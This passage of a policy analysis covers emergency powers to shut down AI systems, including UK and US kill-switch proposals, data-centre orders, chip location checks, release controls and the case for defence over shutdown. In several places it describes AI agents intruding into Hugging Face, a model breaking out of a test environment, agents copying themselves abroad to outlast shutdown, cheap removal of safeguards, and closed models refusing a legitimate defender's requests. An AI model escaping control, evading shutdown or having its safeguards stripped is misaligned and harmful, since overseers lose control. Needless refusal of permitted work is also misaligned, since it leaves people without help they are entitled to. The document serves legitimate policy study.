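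The revision created a new problem, though, because the minister could direct the shutdown of an AI system itself only if someone had deployed it on a substantial scale. For a private copy, the minister could direct only the shutdown of the data centre. The regulations might allow something less drastic, but the draft does not require it. A faulty cross-reference also ties the right to go to the High Court to the subsection on prison sentences instead of the one on closing premises.

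In *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on September 3 that peers called the proposed shutdown power a "vital safety net". Clement-Jones argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The Bill already lets ministers give regulated bodies directions on national security grounds, and a minister might try to use that power against a data centre. Clement-Jones's amendment would have removed the doubt about whether ministers could order a shutdown.

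The government rejected the proposal on September 11. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work and the Bill's other protections. Officials were still considering further targeted measures. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes a blunter objection that a British switch would not help against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

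The spokesperson's answer is a good reply to anyone who hopes to stop a model everywhere, but a weaker one to the case for stopping a single copy that someone is using in an attack. Miotti's first example was of this kind, and the spokesperson did not explain why ministers should lack a clear power to deal with it.

A Lords Grand Committee can pass an amendment only if nobody present objects, so the government's opposition was enough to keep the clause out at that stage. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) begins at clause 37, after the point where peers would have dealt with the proposed clause.

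Narayan later promised to "legislate wherever necessary" on AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government then proposed an AI clause of its own on October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations.

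Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse. She argues that if an energy company built something on an open-weight model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her. On either account, the clause could help officials detect and identify a dangerous system, but it would not replace the shutdown power that officials had refused.

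### Applying new clause 12 to the five test cases

The British proposals would add most in case 2, where several companies host an open-weight model. None of the ten hosts in the earlier example earned enough for the AI Kill Switch Act to apply. Suppose three of them rent space in large British data centres and have many British customers. Under Sobel's clause, the minister could direct those data centres to shut down the model, regardless of what the hosts earn or who trained it. The other seven could keep serving British users from abroad. Clement-Jones's version might cover them as AI providers, but a host with no staff or property in Britain could ignore a direction.

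It isn't clear how the minister should count users, a problem similar to adding up revenue under the American bill. If each of the three hosts has 5,000 British users, the model has 15,000, which might be "substantial" even if 5,000 is not. The right count depends on whether the "AI system" is the model itself or each host's service, and the definition could support either reading.

In case 1, where only the developer serves a closed model, a British direction could stop the model running in a London data centre but not in one in Virginia. Clement-Jones's version could cover OpenAI's internal research model if it ran on British servers, but Sobel's would not, because OpenAI had not made the model available to anyone outside the company.

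In case 5, the data centre can switch off an unclaimed agent's rented server even if nobody knows who started the agent. This gives an order to the data centre a clear advantage over one to the developer of an open-weight model. The "used or deployed" condition would probably stop the minister using Sobel's clause unless the agent served the public, whereas Clement-Jones's clause would allow the closure of the data centre. The agent could keep running if it had already copied itself to a host abroad.

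Neither version would do much in cases 3 and 4, where the AI can run on home computers outside any data centre. Authorities could pursue private copies on British cloud networks one at a time. They could also remove rented machines from a peer-to-peer network, but the remaining members would take over the work.

### The cost of closing a shared building

The precision of a shutdown order depends on who receives it. A data-centre operator that rents space and electricity to customers with their own servers can cut power to a rack but may not know what is running on it. A cloud company can close one customer's account or stop one rented machine. A model's host can stop that model without disrupting the rest of its business.

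An order to close a whole data centre could do serious damage. Westminster Brief reported that, during the Lords debate in July, the government said it wanted to regulate data centres because they hold NHS patient records and financial systems. The tax authority and the NHS also have multi-year agreements with the big cloud companies. Onwurah had spent seven years asking ministers how much the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft, and found that nobody tracked it. A minister who closed a large data centre might not know in advance which public services would fail.

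Suppose an AI host uses 2 of the 100 racks in a building. If the operator can isolate those two, it can stop the model with little harm to anyone else. If it can only cut power to the whole building, it also shuts down the other 98 racks, which might hold a hospital's records or process a bank's payments. The equipment and drills in Sobel's clause would make isolation more practical, and the minister could direct the shutdown of the AI system alone. But nothing in the clause requires the minister to try that first. A poorly targeted direction could therefore cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which is one of the catastrophic risks in the clause's emergency test.

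Closing a data centre does the most harm to customers without a backup at another site. A hospital with a backup might lose very little, and an AI host with one would keep running. Someone who expects the authorities to intervene will probably have arranged a backup.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a broader objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, so shutting everything down because one agent misbehaved could do more damage than the incident. The article recommends finding out which credentials and network connections each agent can use, then withdrawing only those. This is sensible for a business dealing with its own agents, and it also supports designing any government power around individual accounts and machines. It doesn't help much when the person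 running the agent is an attacker who wants it to keep its access.

### Identifying cloud customers

Other proposals would help authorities find the right system or customer before they issue an order. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A company would collect each customer's name, address, contact details, payment details and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have to make sure its foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks.

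The rule would be most useful in case 5. If investigators traced an agent to an American cloud account, the company could give them the customer's name and possibly identify other accounts the same person had opened. The rule would also make it harder for an agent to open a new account by itself. If the department found that particular foreign customers, or customers in particular countries, were using American cloud services for malicious hacking, it could restrict or forbid their accounts.

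The checks would miss customers who used stolen identities or front companies, and the duty would not cover American customers or foreign cloud companies with no connection to an American one. Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't show which model they are running. In practice, a cloud company might have to question every customer to work out who was foreign, much as Anthropic would have had to do in June.

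The department took comments until April 2024 but had issued no final rule by the end of 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, but the identity checks were based on an older order that the revocation did not affect. SB 1047 would have introduced similar checks on customers of large computing clusters in California, but Newsom vetoed it.

### Verifying the location of chips

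Location verification would help authorities find the machines. A server at a known location sends a message to an AI chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of cable between them. If a chip answers a server in London within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away by cable, so it cannot be in Beijing, which is over 8,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because a busy network or a deliberate delay could make a nearby chip look distant.

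The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location check on the advanced chips covered by American export controls. Exporters would have to report chips found where they shouldn't be. The sponsors were mainly worried about smuggling to China, but the checks would also help with a shutdown by giving authorities a better record of where large numbers of chips are, including in undeclared data centres. Authorities could then look for the building's operator and, if the building is abroad, ask that country's government for help.

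Location verification would not reveal what a chip was running or turn it off. That would require a separate remote off-switch, which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed in August 2025 because hackers could exploit it. A rule for newly exported chips would not cover many chips that people already own, so it would do little for cases 3 and 4. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan recommended exploring location checks, and in December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for them. Neither house had passed the bill by the end of the year.

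### Powers over whole networks

Some existing laws reach further than any of these proposals because they apply to communications networks. Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. Congress wrote the law for telephones, telegraphs and broadcasting, and it is uncertain how much of the internet a court would let a president close under it.

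Britain has an equivalent power that can be used in peacetime. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, the Secretary of State can order the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service. The minister must reasonably believe this is necessary to protect public safety or public health, or in the interests of national security. A company that only runs AI models probably doesn't provide a communications service, but the company that connects its data centre to the internet does. The minister may therefore be able to cut off a British data centre indirectly, although the internet provider's other customers could lose their connections too.

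Powers to cut internet access could affect private users and peer-to-peer networks, which an order to a data centre largely misses. Disconnecting volunteers would stop them from sharing a model across their homes. However, anyone with a complete copy could keep using it offline, and participants in other countries could carry on. Unless internet providers could recognise and block the network's traffic, the government would have to disconnect households that had nothing to do with it. A national shutdown is possible, as Egypt showed when it cut almost all of its internet access for five days in 2011. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. A country whose hospitals, shops and banks depend more heavily on the internet could expect to lose far more.

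Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who called a worldwide shutdown almost impossible, examined the most extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He imagined an AI that had escaped human control and spread to computers around the world. The options were to disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shut down the global internet, or release software to find and remove the AI.

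He found none of them promising. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks with no central switch, so shutting it down would take cooperation among governments and companies that have never rehearsed it. Software built to hunt down the AI would have to outperform it, and people might lose control of that software too. Electromagnetic pulses could wreck power grids and the services that depend on them across whole continents, and some of the computers running the AI might survive.

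## Controlling models before their weights are published

Vermeer's options would all apply after an AI had spread. In the third approach, governments act while the weights are still on servers that the developer controls, when a single decision can keep them there. Rules for this stage are called release controls, and they might require testing or a licence, or forbid publication.

### The irreversibility argument

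The case for release controls runs as follows:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies will persist whatever the developer or a government does later.
2. Anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.
3. Without safeguards, some models could help a person cause a catastrophe.
4. Governments should therefore make sure that somebody decides whether a model is safe to publish before its developer publishes it.

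Few people dispute that copies persist, but a copy is useless without hardware that can run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming card. A government could therefore focus on the businesses with enough hardware to run the model instead of on the file. One objection is that one or two rented servers with eight leading AI chips each would be enough, which a criminal group could afford. The hardware needed to run a model of a given size also gets cheaper over time.

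Removing safeguards is cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 training a Llama model with 70 billion weights until it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. Developers might be able to make this harder by training a model so that its refusals survive further training, or by trying to erase dangerous knowledge from it. They can also leave that knowledge out of the training data. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, told them that leaving offensive cyber material out of training is cost-effective but cannot remove all the risk.

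Someone who has the missing material can train the model on it. *Beyond the Binary* describes the more ambitious techniques as early-stage and says that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. Closed models have weak safeguards too, as the dispute over Anthropic's Fable showed, but their developers can fix a gap for everyone at once.

The claim about catastrophe is the most contested. *Beyond the Binary* conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Later evidence is more worrying but still falls short of catastrophe. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight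 AI Models*, Uren (2026) expects open-weight models to be capable of something like the Hugging Face intrusion before long.

Supporters of release controls reply that waiting for proof defeats the purpose, because the proof would come from a model that was already public. This is a good reason to act under uncertainty. But a government could use the same reasoning to refuse any new model, so it also needs a way to weigh the risk against what people lose when a developer withholds the weights.

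Restricting the release of model weights could deprive defenders of useful tools, as Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion shows. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren quotes the company as saying that the analysis took hours instead of days.

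Delay has a clear advantage in that publication cannot be undone. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the benefits lost and the harm prevented. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a year, the model has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and a year of testing would catch a dangerous model half the time. A year's delay would then have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the harm, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $200 billion. A severe pandemic would easily exceed that amount, but most cyber attacks would not.

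### Graded release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers release each model only as widely as they can show to be safe. Its proposal amounts to three tiers:

- **Open download.** Anyone can have the weights. This would remain the rule for most models.
- **Restricted access.** This is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Vetted researchers could download the weights, or work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them run experiments without receiving the weights.
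- **No release.** Some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open access.

Vetted downloads already exist in medicine. UK Biobank, for example, gives health data only to approved researchers who meet its security standards.

A model's tier would depend on how it performed in tests for specific threats, such as helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The report gives no figures for the thresholds. It proposes that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, develop them with experts on chemical and biological weapons. Security agencies could contribute classified information. The report recommends the UK institute's "safety case" method, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety and backs it with evidence and argument. Developers would do the assessment before release. The report calls for enforceable standards, ideally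 through international certification, but doesn't specify which agency could overrule a developer that wanted to publish anyway.

Setting the thresholds would be difficult even for experts who agreed on the facts. The report compares two studies of biological risk, one by the National Academies of Sciences and one by RAND. Both concluded that the AI systems of the time could not fully automate creating a biological weapon. But the National Academies focused on specialised tools for biological design, while RAND looked at general-purpose models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level. A government relying on the first study might only have monitored general-purpose models, while one relying on the second might have restricted them.

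Without shared standards, each company decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights. In 2025 Anthropic said that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* points out that weeks later DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best, since general benchmarks do not measure how useful a model is for making weapons.

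The restricted tier is also vulnerable to leaks, because one dishonest or careless recipient can permanently make the weights available to anyone. Meta offered its first LLaMA model as a download to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A sandbox avoids this risk, but somebody has to pay for the servers and supervise their use.

### The EU AI Act

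The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules that become stricter as a model becomes more capable. The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

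The Act doesn't require developers to prepare the documentation for regulators or other companies, or to appoint a representative, if they publish the weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because weights reveal little about the data used to train them. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use from the exemption.

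The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that figure, and a developer can argue that its model should not be classed this way. Lawmakers granted the exemption because publication already makes a model fairly transparent, but transparency doesn't make a model less useful to an attacker. Developers of models with systemic risk must therefore evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

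None of this requires a developer to get permission before publishing. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code focuses on safeguards and documentation before release because a developer can hardly monitor an open-weight model afterwards.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

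Suppose a company in Paris publishes a model and the Commission asks for a recall a month later. The company can delete the file from its page, shut down its service and ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove their copies. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The company cannot do any of these things to a copy that someone else has already downloaded, and the Commission's request does not bind the person who has it.

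A recall could still reduce new downloads and give cautious European businesses a reason to stop using the model. The power probably matters most before publication, when the threat of a fine might persuade a developer to test more carefully or withhold the weights.

### American proposals on testing and prohibition

The United States has no binding equivalent. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *US lawmakers want the power to pull the plug*. The order gave agencies until August 1 to set up a voluntary review and a classified process for measuring hacking ability and deciding which models to cover. Because the review is voluntary, a developer can decline it or publish the model regardless of what the reviewers find. A future president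 could also revoke the order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

A Senate bill would make testing compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that the bill defines "deploy" to include an open-source release. The duty would therefore apply before a model's weights were published. But American courts might treat publishing code as protected speech, which would make the duty harder to defend.

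Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to intervene even earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced their plan on September 3, 2026, and they unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

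The definition of superintelligence could affect open-weight models in particular. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Suppose a model falls just short of this level but would reach it with a few weeks of further training. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to predict what other people might achieve with them. The summary doesn't specify how much work counts as an easy modification.

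The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which for a published model would mean finding every copy. The bill relies on deterrence to avoid such a search. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's launch that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", and the bill's sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both this bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

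### American trade controls

The Biden administration tried to control weights through export law in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the rule was meant to keep the models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, hacking or mass surveillance.

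The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. As open-weight models improved, the rule would therefore have covered fewer closed ones. A developer could also have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, which is irreversible. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

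Trump's officials later threatened Chinese developers directly. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to supply controlled technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied on July 27 that Washington was politicising trade and technology. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the same day.

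A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American chips and so to train its next model. It would not stop anyone from downloading the current one, because the list restricts only what Americans send to a company. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and has since published GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face used against its intruders. Uren thinks the threats were mainly meant to protect American investment, and he quotes an OpenAI executive who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, October 16, 2026) still described American sanctions as "potential".

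### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government has more influence than the US government over which open-weight models people can download. Chinese companies supply nearly all up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The article discusses a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

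The ministry published a draft on October 16. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

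The company could still offer such a model to foreign customers through an online service without a licence, but installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by October 20, while four had passed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. A developer could deliberately keep a model just below the size limit. The ranking condition is harder to plan for, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often differ.

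Like the American rule of January 2025, the draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The ministry says it would then use automatic licensing for open-source development, so exports could go ahead once a company had registered them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If officials apply the rule this way, they would have a record of most open releases but would not stop them.

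The draft would also ban the export of some technologies outright, including AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Automatic licences would not cover these technologies, but the exemption for public technology would. It isn't clear whether a company publishing such a model for the first time would be making a forbidden export or turning the model into exempt public technology.

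Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models but has not chosen to. Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. The draft may not be the reason, since Alibaba had kept a top model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons.

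Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. According to ChinaTalk, this might include publishing weights, because the registration form covers exports made without a contract. Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal on December 3.

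### A model from a country without the rule

If the United States, Britain and the EU all forbade developers to publish dangerous models, a company in a country with no such rule could still publish one with 1.5 trillion weights, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly the most computing any Chinese model had used by October 2026, according to ChinaTalk.

This model would be above some of the thresholds in current laws and proposals and below others. It used twice as much computing as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. It would also fall below both numerical limits in China's draft.

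Common thresholds would not solve the larger problem that the publisher is outside the reach of every government that has the rule. Those governments could tell domestic hosts and businesses to stop using the model, and could try to deny the publisher chips, but they could not stop their residents from downloading the file.

The foreign model also weakens the case for delaying a similar one at home. In the earlier example, a year of testing was worthwhile if the harm would exceed $200 billion. If the foreign model would cause nine-tenths of the same harm anyway, the delay would still cost the domestic developer $1 billion but prevent only a tenth as much harm, so the total harm would have to exceed $2 trillion to justify it.

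Supporters of release controls can reasonably reply that an agreement would not need to include every government, because very few countries have companies that can train a leading model. If the United States, China and the EU enforced the same rule, it would cover most of the best open-weight models. A company elsewhere would need time to catch up, and defenders could use that time to fix the weaknesses an attacker might exploit.

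Such an agreement would be hard to maintain, though. Chinese developers won users around the world by publishing their weights, and a country that didn't join could do the same with less competition. The agreement would also come too late for any dangerous model already public.

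## Relying on defence and tracing instead of shutdown

Supporters of the fourth approach accept that some AI systems will keep running, and want governments to prepare society to withstand them. An AI system used in a cyber attack usually exploits an existing weakness, such as unpatched software or a stolen password. If a hospital fixes a flaw in its records system, the fix works against a closed model, a private copy of an open-weight model or a human hacker, without anyone having to find the operator first. Supporters also argue that a shutdown mandate burdens companies that can already switch off their models, without reaching the copies that no company controls.

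Opponents of a mandate don't all reason this way. Some of their objections would apply even if every AI system had a single operator.

### Objections to a shutdown mandate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a cyber intrusion. He also sees a First Amendment problem, because a government that can turn off a communications system could abuse that power. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears about speech.

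The June order to Anthropic gives this worry some support. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, points out that the government published no technical finding and no threshold that the models had crossed, and that no independent party reviewed the decision. But the government issued the order without a shutdown statute. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred and let the company go to court. If Congress rejects the bill because officials might abuse it, those officials will still have the export law they used in June.

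Thierer also predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. This could happen if inspectors checked only that a company had an off-switch and not how quickly it noticed problems, which was the slow step in the Hugging Face case. But with no mandate in place, OpenAI failed for weeks to act on early signs of trouble, so competition had not produced a very high standard either.

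His third concern is foreign competition. He compares AI with commercial drones, where American companies faced years of approvals while China came to dominate the market. The comparison fits a licensing system better than an emergency power, since the Kill Switch Act would not make anyone wait for permission to release a model. His point that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems is stronger.

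Other critics think the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests a single point of control. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is right about a model that thousands of people have copies of, but less convincing for her own example, an AI attack on national infrastructure, where stopping the copies involved might be enough. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, also a security company, concedes in the same article that a switch would not address every risk. He still thinks it would set an emergency baseline for developers of the most advanced models, whereas Thierer fears companies will treat it as the most they need to do.

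President Trump opposes a mandate as unnecessary regulation. In his executive order of June 2, he expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). In early September, American officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach too (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Yet his administration cut off Anthropic's models ten days after the order. His position is therefore closer to opposing a standing duty on companies than to opposing shutdowns, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is centralised.

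### The open-weight letter

The argument that defenders need open models has the most corporate support. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers dated July 24, began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of August 3, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

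The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also think that more people can examine an open model and find its flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

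That last point is almost the reverse of the case for shutdown orders. An order to Anthropic works because one company controls every copy of its models, but this also means that everyone who depends on them loses access at once. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it. The signatories see this as an advantage of open models, but it also makes it hard for a minister to stop a dangerous one.

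Many signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft's chief executive has argued that such models will help customers control their AI costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence for the security argument, though their financial interest doesn't make it wrong.

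Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite interest and did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. He was worried about cyber and biological attacks, but said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Attackers can also download whatever defenders can. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop refusing requests.

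The letter is an argument against release controls and doesn't mention shutdown orders. A company could agree with all of it and still accept a duty to switch off its own closed service in an emergency.

### What the Hugging Face case can show

Supporters of open models often cite Hugging Face's switch from closed models to the open-weight GLM 5.2 after the July intrusion. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, said the closed models' safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking", according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The closed models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, were also slower and more expensive. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 itself, so it could keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own machines.

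Accounts differ on how much GLM 5.2 contributed. Jernite said it helped contain the attack very quickly. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says Hugging Face used the model after its security team had contained the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes using the model to investigate, which both accounts support. A separate AI system that Hugging Face used to sort security alerts first detected the intrusion, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

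The case shows that safeguards on a closed model can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model available in July 2026 could do the work instead. It would take more evidence than one case to establish how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself, which a small hospital would lack.

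Closed models may also be able to help such defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give selected users access to their strongest hacking models. A company that had joined one of these programmes before an attack might have got the same analysis, though it would have had to send the attacker's data to another firm.

The timing of the response is better evidence for the fourth approach than the choice of model. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had fixed the flaws the agents used and replaced the exposed credentials. It did not yet know which model was responsible, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later. A government that wanted to order a shutdown on July 16 would not have known whom to order, while Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who the attacker was. The defence was far from perfect, because the agents had already reached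 internal data.

Congress could make the same response harder for federal agencies. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced in October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. If it passed, an agency in Hugging Face's position would have to find a model other than GLM 5.2.

### Whether a shutdown moves users to open models

Some opponents think a shutdown could leave the government with less control than before. If the government orders a company to switch off a closed model, its customers will look for a substitute. If an open-weight model is nearly as good, some of them will download it and run it themselves. The company can then no longer see what they are doing, and the next order will not reach them. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, makes an international version of this displacement argument,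 saying "We get someone else's AI" if the United States slows down while others speed up.

The June order should be a good test because substitutes were available. Krikorian notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code that week and Z.ai released GLM 5.2 days later. More than 80 security leaders protested in a letter that the order took tools away from defenders while comparable abilities existed elsewhere. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, one of the letter's signatories, admits that none of this proves the open models had matched Anthropic's.

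But he gives no figures for how many users moved, and the availability of a substitute doesn't show that people adopted it. The closest replacement he mentions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was another closed model. In a simulated cyber attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Someone who switched to GPT-5.5 would still have been using a service that its developer could turn off.

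Download figures from before and after June 12 would help, but they would be hard to interpret because a rise in downloads of GLM 5.2 might have followed from its release rather than from the order. A year-long ban would be a better test than this interruption, because Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried it, and few businesses would have had time by then to buy hardware and rebuild their software around another model.

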